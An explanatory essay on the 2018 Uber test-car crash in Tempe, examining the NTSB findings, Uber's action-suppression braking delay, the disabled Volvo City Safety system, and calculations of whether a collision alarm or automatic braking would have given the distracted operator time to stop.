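# Collision Alarms and Automatic Braking When a Human Operator Is Responsible for Stopping the Vehicle

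## The Tempe crash and the choice it raised

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads with a person in the driver's seat who is responsible for stopping the car in an emergency. This arrangement depends on that person noticing, often within a second or two, a danger that the car's software has mishandled. Two devices common on ordinary cars could help. A collision alarm, which the car industry calls forward collision warning, signals that a crash ahead is likely so that the person can brake or steer. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself when a crash is imminent. How supervised self-driving cars should use these devices became a pressing question after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

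At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate. Its investigators used the vehicle's logs, video of the road and of the person in the driver's seat, and that person's phone records.

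### The driving system and its operator

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with an automated driving system that used a laser scanner (lidar) on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system ran only on routes that Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night. While on, it did all the steering, accelerating and braking, including for lane changes, overtaking, turns and stops at traffic lights. On the night of the crash, it had been driving for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe.

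Uber's system differed from the driver assistance sold in ordinary cars. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, explained the distinction to the US Senate the day after the agency adopted its findings, in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019). Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. It counts as Level 2 on the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. An automated driving system, which belongs to Levels 3 to 5, takes over the whole driving task within set limits. The NTSB put Uber's design at Level 4 based on the vehicle Uber hoped to build. In March 2018, the human in it still had a Level 2 driver's job, which was to watch constantly and catch the system's failures.

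Uber called this person the vehicle operator. With the system on, the operator had to watch the road and the system's behaviour, take control in an emergency, and note unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, operators also had to hover over the steering wheel and the brakes at all times, ready to intervene. If the operator braked, steered or accelerated, the system switched off immediately and gave her control.

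Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. It forbade them to use hand-held phones. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to log events on a laptop. Then it installed the tablet, which cut logging to a tap or two, and gave both jobs to one person. The operator in the Tempe crash switched to working alone on 25 October 2017. The NTSB pointed out that a lone operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or remind her of her duties.

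### The Volvo's own alarm and brake

The XC90 had left the factory with crash-avoidance equipment that Volvo sells as City Safety. When active, it works in three stages, which Volvo's *City Safety*, in the XC90 owner's manual, lists as collision warning, brake support and automatic braking. The warning is a flashing red light, a sound and a pulse of the brakes that the driver can feel, though there is no pulse at lower speeds or when the car is already braking or accelerating hard. If the risk grows, brake support strengthens the driver's own braking where it is too weak. Automatic braking comes last and, according to the V90 edition of *City Safety*, is for a driver who has not yet begun to take evasive action.

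Volvo intended City Safety as a backstop. The XC40 edition of Volvo's *City Safety™* says the function acts as late as possible to avoid needless intervention, and the XC90 edition tells drivers never to wait for the warning. City Safety also stops reacting to pedestrians above a certain speed, but the published figures for that speed differ. The NTSB gives 43 mph for the crash vehicle, the S90 edition gives about the same, and the XC90 edition gives 50 mph. The difference matters because the car was traveling at between 44 and 45 mph for most of its approach to Herzberg, above the lower limit but below the higher one.

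None of this equipment was active that night. City Safety turned off automatically when Uber's system was on, and it came back on only when a person drove manually.

### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. A car travelling at that speed can stop within that distance with gentle braking. The system did not brake for her because of how its software predicted objects' paths.

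The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class (a vehicle in a traffic lane will normally continue along it) and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already found it. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded this history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalking. The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

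It never once classified Herzberg that way. In the software's output, a woman walking across the road became a string of separate objects, each of them stationary or travelling up the road in the next lane. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; no path predicted |
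| −5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the Volvo's path |
| −4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the Volvo's path |
| −3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| −2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the Volvo's path |
| −2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
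| −1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; system plans to pass on the right |
| −1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the Volvo's path; emergency recognised, action suppression begins |
| −0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Action suppression ends; audible alert; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| −0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |
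| +0.7 | 37 | | Operator brakes |

Before the alert, the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not in reaction to Herzberg.

### One second of suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³. The situation 1.2 seconds before impact exceeded both limits. The Volvo was moving at 19.3 metres per second with roughly 22 metres to go, so stopping short of Herzberg required a deceleration of $v^2/2d \approx 8.4$ m/s². The Tempe police estimated that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained.

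When the system detected an emergency, it withheld its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger persisted and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

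So the system braked hard for collisions it could still prevent and gently for those it could not, which seems backwards if the aim is to limit injury. The alert, which was meant to announce the slowdown, sounded only after a second of suppression, and only when the system's own braking could no longer prevent the collision. In Tempe it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the Volvo covered about three and a half metres in that time. The operator had already looked up about a second before impact, so her late turn of the wheel was probably not a response to the alert.

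### The alert that did sound

Many accounts of the crash wrongly say that the car had no way to alert its operator. The error goes back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which says, "The system is not designed to alert the operator." Fortune (2018) printed that sentence the same day, and MIT Technology Review wrote that Uber had failed to create a way to alert the operator to brake.

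The NTSB specified in its final report, eighteen months later, that no alert marked the start of action suppression but one sounded when it ended. The vehicle also issued an audible takeover request, a signal for the operator to resume driving, when the system was about to switch itself off, for instance at the edge of the mapped area. Nineteen minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, it alerted the operator to a disengagement, and she took manual control three seconds later.

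Other parts of the early account changed too. The reported time at which the system recognised the emergency changed from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact, and the reported threshold for emergency braking changed from 6.5 to 7 m/s². The operator had told investigators that she was monitoring the system's tablet. The content provider's records later showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

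These corrections affect the case for an alarm, which people made before the corrections were available. Templeton (2018), in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, accepted that a developer might leave hard braking to a human while its software still raised too many false detections. But he found it very odd that the car gave no signal at all, such as a sound, a message on the screen, flashing lights or a light jab of the brakes. He estimated that an operator alerted 1.3 seconds before impact would have needed at least half a second to react and would still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed, perhaps without killing her. Templeton wrote on the day the preliminary report came out, and he wrongly concluded from it that the car gave no alert and that the operator had been looking at diagnostics. A narrower form of his objection still holds, because Uber had built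 an alert but set it to come at the end of the one-second suppression period instead of the beginning.

### Why Uber held back the brakes and disabled Volvo's

Uber said it used action suppression because it feared false alarms. The system was still in development and would sometimes detect a hazard where none existed. Without a delay, the car would then have made violent manoeuvres unnecessarily. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the final report, describes the operator as the main safeguard in such moments. Uber expected the operator to tell a real emergency from a software error.

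The worry had some basis, because a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not break these down by cause, so they don't show how often sudden braking was the reason. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable, but it objected to combining that delay with not braking when braking could only soften the impact.

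Uber's explanation to the investigators concerned the fear of violent manoeuvres. That fear explains why the system withheld braking much better than it explains why it gave no alarm. A false alarm does not jolt the people in the car. Its main drawback is that people may learn to ignore it, a different problem from the one Uber described.

The Volvo equipment was off for other reasons. According to both companies, City Safety's radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no way to rank competing commands if City Safety and Uber's system both tried to brake. Radar interference could have corrupted the alarm as well as automatic braking, but the ranking problem concerned the brakes, and a collision alarm sends them no command except its brake pulse. If Uber had separated the radar frequencies before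 the crash, as it did afterward, it could apparently have kept the alarm's light and sound without solving the ranking problem.

Uber gave up substantial protection, according to Volvo's own simulation, in which the alarm sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic brake prevented the collision in most variations. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities.

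### Probable cause and the options for design

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the poorer monitoring that sets in when a person supervises a system that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's Department of Transportation. The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault, which is outside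 its mandate.

The NTSB did not name the missing early alarm or the disabled brake in that statement, although its separate findings cover the Volvo equipment. One of those findings is that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the NTSB also judged, from decades of research, that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If that is right, a developer cannot rely on the operator's attention alone.

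The simplest design gives the operator no aid and relies on her eyes. Uber's came close to this, given how late its alert sounded.

A collision alarm alone leaves the stopping to the operator, so it has to sound early enough to cover her response time (from the start of the alarm to the start of her braking or steering) and the braking itself. Its timing also depends on the software that triggers it. An alarm tied to Uber's collision predictions could hardly have sounded earlier than 1.2 seconds before impact, because until then the system either placed Herzberg outside the Volvo's path or had a plan to steer around her. An earlier alarm would have had to come from separate equipment, such as Volvo's, or from a rule that sounded the alarm when the software kept changing its classification of an object.

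An attention alert sounds when the operator looks away from the road for too long, whether or not anything lies ahead. It does not require the vehicle to recognise a pedestrian, which the vehicle failed to do in Tempe. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but used it to make recordings that supervisors rarely reviewed. The Volvo's factory function for detecting driver alertness was also off whenever Uber's system was driving, according to the NTSB's preliminary report.

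Automatic emergency braking removes the human response time, but the car sometimes brakes hard when it doesn't need to. Uber had designed action suppression to prevent this false braking.

A developer can also combine these aids, as Volvo does by issuing a warning before the automatic brake engages. Adding a second source of braking to a vehicle that already drives itself requires a priority rule for which command the vehicle follows when those from the operator, the driving system and the emergency brake conflict. The brake module in the Tempe car had no such rule for Uber's system and Volvo's emergency brake.

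## Whether an alarm would have come in time

An alarm would have prevented the collision only if the car had detected a hazard, the alarm had drawn the operator's eyes to the road, enough time had remained to avoid Herzberg, and the operator had used that time to brake or steer correctly. Even a late or clumsy response, though, could have made the collision less severe.

Uber's system identified a hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact, although it had detected an object much earlier. An alarm that depended on the system identifying a hazard could hardly have sounded sooner.

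Volvo's factory alarm, which did not depend on that judgement, sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in Volvo's simulation. In May 2018, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, suggested that the driving software itself could give an earlier signal by beeping for obstacles that it had detected but was not going to slow for (*Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*).

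### Where the operator was looking

Volvo's alarm would have sounded while the operator was looking down. The NTSB counted 23 glances in the in-car video toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, during about the last three minutes before the crash. Seven of them lasted at least three seconds. The final one began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

A loud sound would very probably have ended that glance, but the operator would still have needed time to respond. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the system announced a disengagement. That takeover request wasn't urgent, so her response time is a poor guide to how fast she could have moved. Still, a three-second response to the Volvo alarm would have come after the impact.

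The NTSB thinks the operator looked up on her own about a second before impact, so an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would hardly have changed where she looked. In the second she had, she managed only a last-moment turn of the wheel. According to *Death By Uber Part 2*, by Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, the Tempe police measured only half a second between the first frame in which her eyes were above the dashboard and the impact. If the police were right, an alarm at 1.2 seconds might have brought her eyes up half a second sooner, which is roughly when the NTSB thinks she looked up.

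### Response time and impact speed

Whether enough time remained is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ and an alarm sounds $T$ seconds before it would hit someone. If the operator's response time is $r$, the car has $v(T-r)$ of road left when braking starts. With a constant deceleration $a$, it hits at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,v\,(T-r)}$$

or stops short if the quantity under the root is negative. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and the 0.92 g that the Tempe police found the car could manage on that road, stopping takes about 21 metres and 2.2 seconds. Braking must begin at least 1.1 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached the pedestrian.

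The right response time to assume is uncertain. Green's *Seeing Pedestrians At Night* gives about 1.5 seconds as normal for a driver when a pedestrian enters the lane. People supervising automation can be slower. Green's *Death By Uber 3* cites a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to a vehicle entering from the left in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds. The early beep could plausibly have sounded 3.8 seconds before impact, when Uber's software began to alternate between two classifications of Herzberg.

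| Response time | Alarm at 1.2 s | Volvo alarm at 2.5 s | Beep at 3.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Hits at 26 mph | Stops 18 m short | Stops 43 m short |
| 1.0 s | Hits at 40 mph | Stops 8 m short | Stops 34 m short |
| 1.5 s | Hits at 44 mph | Hits at 13 mph | Stops 24 m short |
| 2.0 s | Hits at 44 mph | Hits at 32 mph | Stops 14 m short |
| 2.4 s | Hits at 44 mph | Hits at 42 mph | Stops 6 m short |

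To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake within 0.1 seconds of the alarm at 1.2 seconds, within 1.4 seconds of the Volvo alarm, or within 2.7 seconds of the beep. The Volvo column changes abruptly because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so an operator who brakes 0.6 seconds too late to stop hits at 32 mph.

These figures assume that the car held 44 mph until the operator braked, but it was slowing for its turn and hit Herzberg at 39 mph without any braking by the operator. If an alarm had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact and the operator had taken one second to respond, full braking from the logged speed would have lowered the impact speed by about 3 mph, to about 36 mph.

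The figures also assume full braking from the first instant, but brake force takes a moment to build up, and a startled person may not press hard enough. With the Volvo alarm and a one-second response, an operator who braked half as hard would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph instead of stopping in time.

The formula also simplifies in the other direction, by treating Herzberg as standing still in the car's path. She was walking, so a slower car would have given her more time to get clear. With the Volvo alarm and a response time of 1.5 seconds, the car would have reached her about 0.55 seconds later than it did. The police put her walking speed at 1.4 m/s and Green put it at 1.9 m/s, so she would have walked another 0.8 to 1.1 metres. The damage to the car was slightly to the passenger side of centre, and she was walking toward that side. Another metre might have taken her to the edge of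 the car, though perhaps not the rear wheel of her bicycle. The 13 mph collision could have become a glancing one or a miss. A two-second response would have delayed the car by less than 0.1 seconds, too little to help her.

An alarm at 1.2 seconds would therefore not have prevented this crash. It would have lowered the impact speed substantially only if the operator could brake in about half a second, and an operator that ready would probably have been watching the road already. In the comments under Templeton's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, written after the NTSB's final report, someone who appears to be Templeton argued that Uber should have sounded an alarm and braked mildly during the second of action suppression. Another commenter answered that nobody goes from inattention to handling an emergency in one second, and that the alarm would mostly be an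 annoyance. The arithmetic supports the second commenter on the alarm alone, but mild braking would have slowed the car whether or not the operator responded.

### How reliable the 2.5 seconds is

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, with different walking speeds and angles. In each she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the car's sensors worked ideally. According to the NTSB, the simulated equipment registered her as on a collision course once she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view, 50 metres away. A car travelling at nearly 45 mph covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, so the simulated alarm must have sounded almost at the moment of detection. If a real camera had needed half a second longer to recognise a dark figure at night, an operator who took one second to respond to the alarm would have hit her at 13 mph instead of stopping in time.

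Recordings from two forward-facing cameras on the Uber car give some reason to expect such a delay, because Herzberg became visible in them only about two seconds before impact. But Volvo's alarm used a different camera, and the NTSB's investigators found that people at the site could see considerably more than the dash camera's video showed. Lidar doesn't depend on street lighting, and in an early post, *It certainly looks bad for Uber*, Templeton estimated that Uber's lidar should have detected her clearly by the same distance of 50 metres.

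It is also uncertain whether City Safety would have detected the pedestrian, because the Volvo was travelling slightly above the 43 mph that the NTSB gives as the limit for the system's pedestrian detection. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, partly resolved this doubt by driving a standard XC90 at the crash speed toward a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car detected the dummy and braked for it.

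The Volvo alarm could probably have given at most 2.5 seconds of warning. With that much time, a quick operator could have stopped before hitting Herzberg. An operator with an ordinary driver's response time would have narrowly missed her or hit her at low speed, and one as slow as the supervisors in the simulator would have hit her at nearly full speed.

### What an attentive operator could have done

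The operator could have had more time by watching the road than the Volvo alarm offered. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was finishing a bend and was still under an overpass. Drivers in bends don't usually look outside their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her then. By 3.9 seconds the road was straight, and Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left, 243 feet (74 metres) ahead, where an attentive driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, would have stopped the car in time.

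Those figures look too low. The NTSB seems to have taken the time to impact at constant speed and subtracted the 2.1 seconds it calculated for a full stop. But a car braking evenly to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so it can start braking about a second later than the NTSB allowed. Based on the logged distances, an attentive operator would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking from the end of the bend, or 4.2 from the first detection. An operator who relied on the Volvo alarm would have had 1.4 seconds.

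Green thinks the NTSB was too optimistic about what attentive people can do. He mainly criticizes the police study behind the claim that the crash was avoidable. In that study, an officer driving toward the site at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in the road with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The police reduced this to 143 feet to allow for drivers who don't expect a pedestrian and for those who notice things late. A car traveling at 44 mph covers that distance in 2.2 seconds.

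Green objects that the colleague was standing in the wrong place, because Herzberg was probably still on the median when the Uber car was 637 feet away. He starts from 350 feet, applies a stricter correction for drivers who notice late, and estimates that a driver would have had about one second to respond. A forensic handbook that the police used gives a response time of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds after a driver detects someone in front of the car. Green concludes that many normal drivers, and possibly most, would have hit her.

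He is right about the placement of the test pedestrian, but his substitute figure of 350 feet is how far away Herzberg was when Uber's sensors first detected her, with nothing blocking the view. It isn't the greatest distance at which a person could have seen her, which is what the corrections are for, so his one second is probably too short.

Green's point about geometry is stronger. A person walking on a collision course stays at a nearly constant angle from the driver's line of sight, so the driver sees little sideways movement that would draw attention. The person's image also stays small until the last 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, when it suddenly grows. Herzberg also came from the left, outside the brightest part of the headlights. But Green's estimate of her walking speed puts her less than six degrees from straight ahead (about the width of three or four fingers at arm's length), so an operator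 scanning the road would have had a fair chance of noticing her.

Green goes further in *Death By Uber 4* and concludes that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with *Death By Uber 3*, where he accepts that her very low odds of avoiding the collision would have been higher if she had been watching the road. He also considers only whether she could have avoided hitting Herzberg at all, whereas the NTSB's finding also covers a less severe impact.

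Jeff Kaufman, who worked at Google, a sister company of the self-driving developer Waymo, reached a view between theirs. In *Uber Self-Driving Crash* (Kaufman, 2019), he repeated his judgement from the dashcam video that a human driver would have seen Herzberg about two seconds before impact, in time to slow dramatically if not to stop. The formula gives an impact at 13 mph with a one-second response, as he supposed, but 32 mph with a 1.5-second response. His main complaint was that the software hadn't kept its record of Herzberg's movement. He argued that if it had, the car would have had plenty of time to stop by itself, but he didn't discuss an alarm.

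### Braking before seeing the pedestrian

Green's account of how hard Herzberg was to notice also casts doubt on whether an alarm would have helped. An operator who intervened only in real emergencies, as Uber expected, would have looked for the hazard before braking. If Herzberg became conspicuous only in the last 0.75 seconds, an operator who looked up when the Volvo alarm sounded and searched the road would have found her too late to stop. Even if the operator had responded in 0.6 seconds, the shortest time in Green's range, the car would have hit her at about 41 mph.

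An operator who braked at the sound, without first looking for the cause, would have had the full benefit of the alarm. The Volvo alarm's value in Tempe therefore depended on what the operator had learned to do when she heard it. Braking before looking makes sense only if the alarm is usually right. Green faults Uber's system for not issuing a takeover request five seconds before impact or, failing that, 1.2 seconds before. By his own estimates of response time, only the earlier request would have helped much.

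Steering takes less time than stopping. A hard swerve with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves a car 1.5 metres in about 0.8 seconds. But the operator has to choose a side, and an ordinary alarm doesn't indicate one. Herzberg was walking from left to right. The operator steered left, toward the space behind her, which was the better choice. Uber's software had planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking toward. A person who looks up with only a second to react could easily make the same mistake.

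### A beep for obstacles the software dismissed

A beep at 3.8 seconds would have left enough time even for a slow operator, but it is harder to say whether any sensible rule would have triggered one. Templeton was responding to a leak, published by the news site The Information, that Uber's software had detected Herzberg and ignored her as it might ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road. He suggested that software could sound a tone to alert the operator when it dismisses an obstacle in this way, and he thought such cases would be rare enough for the tone to be tolerable. He also recognized that operators would soon ignore constant beeping and that a good system might encourage them to look away. He wanted the tone combined with monitoring of the operator's gaze.

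The NTSB's timeline doesn't support the leak. Uber's software never dismissed Herzberg as debris or a sensor error, but for most of the approach it predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. A reply under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, apparently by Templeton, makes the same correction. An alarm only for suspected false detections would therefore not have sounded in Tempe. Extending it to every object the software classed as harmless would have made it sound almost continuously in traffic, because cars constantly track objects in neighbouring lanes without braking for them.

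The repeated changes in classification are a more promising trigger. They ran from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, so depending on how many changes the rule required, the operator would have had between 2.7 and 1.6 seconds to start braking. But Templeton himself writes in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (Templeton, 2019) that classification errors happen all the time in self-driving systems, so the rule would have needed further conditions, such as the object being in a traffic lane and close to the car's path. Without a count of how often Uber's software met such conditions on ordinary trips, it is impossible to say whether operators would have taken the beep seriously.

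The beep would also have been a signal to look up, and an operator wouldn't be expected to brake hard on hearing it. If it had made her look up by about 3.3 seconds before impact, she would have had about 2.2 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. She would then have been in nearly the same position as the NTSB's attentive operator, so Green's doubts about whether that operator would have seen Herzberg apply to her as well. The argument for the beep is therefore no stronger than the NTSB's finding about attention, but that finding holds up reasonably well against Green's criticism.

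By the time of the NTSB's hearing in November 2019, Templeton blamed the crash mainly on the inattentive operator. He called the lost tracking history the real technical error, but reasoned that every developer's test cars have faults that would cause a crash if nobody were watching. His preferred remedy was automatic monitoring of the operator's gaze. With that in place, he thought one trained operator per car would probably be enough.

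## How early an alarm should sound

In Volvo's simulation, its alarm gave the Tempe operator about 2.5 seconds, enough for a quick response but not a slow one. An alarm's designers decide how slow a response to allow for. An earlier alarm lets more people stop in time, but it also sounds more often when there would have been no collision.

### The warning distance

In a common design, sensors measure the distance to the object ahead and how fast the car is closing on it. The software uses an assumed response time and braking rate to calculate how much distance the driver needs to react and brake. The alarm sounds when the remaining distance falls to that figure.

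Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, tested an alarm of this kind for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States. For a stopped vehicle ahead, the warning distance in feet is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{2d} + 1.5\,V + 6.67$$

where $V$ is the car's speed in feet per second and $d$ is the assumed deceleration in feet per second squared (1 g is 32.2). The first term is the braking distance. The second is the distance the car covers during an assumed response time of 1.5 seconds, and the last is a gap of about two metres to spare. If the vehicle ahead is still moving, the calculation also allows for how hard it is braking and which of the two will stop first.

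At 44 mph (64.5 feet per second), with assumed braking of 0.75 g, the three terms come to 86, 97 and 7 feet. The alarm sounds at 190 feet, or 2.9 seconds before impact. Assuming gentler braking of 0.40 g lengthens the braking distance to 162 feet, so the alarm sounds at 265 feet, 4.1 seconds before impact. Changing the response time as well gives these results:

| Assumed braking | Assumed response time | Warning distance at 44 mph | Time before impact |
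|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 g | 1.0 s | 157 ft | 2.4 s |
| 0.75 g | 1.5 s | 190 ft | 2.9 s |
| 0.75 g | 2.5 s | 254 ft | 3.9 s |
| 0.40 g | 1.0 s | 233 ft | 3.6 s |
| 0.40 g | 1.5 s | 265 ft | 4.1 s |
| 0.40 g | 2.5 s | 330 ft | 5.1 s |

Each extra second of assumed response time makes the alarm sound one second earlier at any speed. Assuming weaker braking also makes it sound earlier, and this effect grows with speed. Lowering the assumed braking from 0.75 g to 0.40 g makes the alarm sound 0.7 seconds earlier at 25 mph, 1.2 seconds earlier at 44 mph and 1.7 seconds earlier at 65 mph.

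*Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives the average response time for drivers as 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. American road designers assume 2.5 seconds, to cover slower drivers and unexpected hazards. People supervising a highly automated car in Merat and Jamson's simulator took nearly as long, at 2.4 seconds.

The formula assumes that the car reaches the full braking rate at once, but the drivers Lee and colleagues tested took between 1.4 and 1.9 seconds on average to get from first touching the brake to their hardest braking. Assuming a rate of only 0.40 g leaves some margin for this delay.

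In Tempe, the Volvo's alarm could not have sounded early enough for either setting that assumes 1.5 seconds. The later setting requires an alarm at 58 metres, but in Volvo's simulation the equipment did not register Herzberg as on a collision course until she was 50 metres away. The earlier setting requires an alarm 4.1 seconds before impact, when she had not yet entered the lane next to the car's. The formula applies to an object already in the car's path. When a pedestrian is still walking toward the car's lane, the software also has to predict her path, which may limit how early the alarm can sound more than the formula does.

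### Fixed time-to-collision thresholds

A simpler rule is to sound the alarm when the time to collision, meaning the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below a fixed number of seconds. This rule needs no assumption about braking, but it uses the same threshold at every speed. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.75 g, the formula gives thresholds of 2.4 seconds at 25 mph and 3.5 seconds at 65 mph. A fixed threshold of three seconds is therefore about right at 46 mph, but the alarm would sound too early at town speeds and too late at motorway speeds.

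The fixed rule also sounds the alarm late when a vehicle ahead starts to brake, because the two vehicles are still moving at almost the same speed. In one of Lee and colleagues' test situations, at 35 mph, their early alarm sounded 0.07 seconds after the vehicle ahead began braking. The gap was 87 feet and the closing speed was 0.9 feet per second, so the time to collision was 97 seconds. A three-second threshold would have triggered an alarm about 1.7 seconds later.

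Some newer designs replace both rules with a model that learns to estimate risk. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) reports that its model gave an average warning of 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for an improved time-to-collision rule. Like the formula, the model warned earlier at high speeds than at low ones. Drivers got at least 1.8 seconds in 95% of dangerous situations, which the paper describes as enough for safe braking because the average reaction takes 1.5 seconds. That leaves only 0.3 seconds for braking. With that margin, a car on the road in Tempe could stop before impact only from about 12 mph, and one doing 44 mph would still hit at 37 or 38 mph.

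### Early and late alarms for distracted drivers

Lee and colleagues compared the 0.40 g and 0.75 g settings in a moving-base simulator, with 120 drivers aged 25 to 55. The drivers thought they were judging how realistic the simulator was. Each made two drives, one at 35 mph and one at 55, that ended with the vehicle ahead braking hard. A recorded voice distracted them by asking them to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a fast-changing display. At the end of each drive, pressing the button also made the vehicle ahead brake. Other traffic made it difficult to steer around that vehicle.

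A third of the drivers had no alarm, a third had an early alarm and a third had a late one. On average, the early alarm sounded 0.15 seconds after the vehicle ahead began to brake, and the late alarm sounded 1.34 seconds after.

| | No alarm | Late alarm (0.75 g) | Early alarm (0.40 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations ending in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Average impact speed, counting avoided collisions as zero | 4.74 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
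| Accelerator released, after the vehicle ahead braked | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
| First brake press to hardest braking | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |

Compared with no alarm, the early alarm cut collisions by 80.7% and the late one by 50.0%. Lee and colleagues also report that severity, which they treat as proportional to impact energy, fell by 96.5% with the early alarm and 87.5% with the late one. The severity figures are rougher, since they match the squares of the average speeds in the table, and squaring an average gives too little weight to the fastest crashes.

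The alarms helped only by getting drivers to lift their foot off the accelerator sooner. Neither alarm made drivers move their foot to the brake faster or brake harder, and those with the early alarm increased their braking more gradually because they had time. Lee and colleagues conclude that an alarm works by returning the driver's attention to the road.

The late alarm halved collisions but hardly changed the average moment when drivers released the accelerator, apparently because it mainly helped the slowest drivers. Lee and colleagues sorted the responses into six patterns. In the worst, drivers released the accelerator only after three seconds and collided 85% of the time. This pattern occurred in 24 of the 77 situations without an alarm, but in only 7 of 80 with the late alarm and 3 of 79 with the early one. So even a late alarm helped many drivers who would otherwise have kept looking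 away, as the operator in Tempe did.

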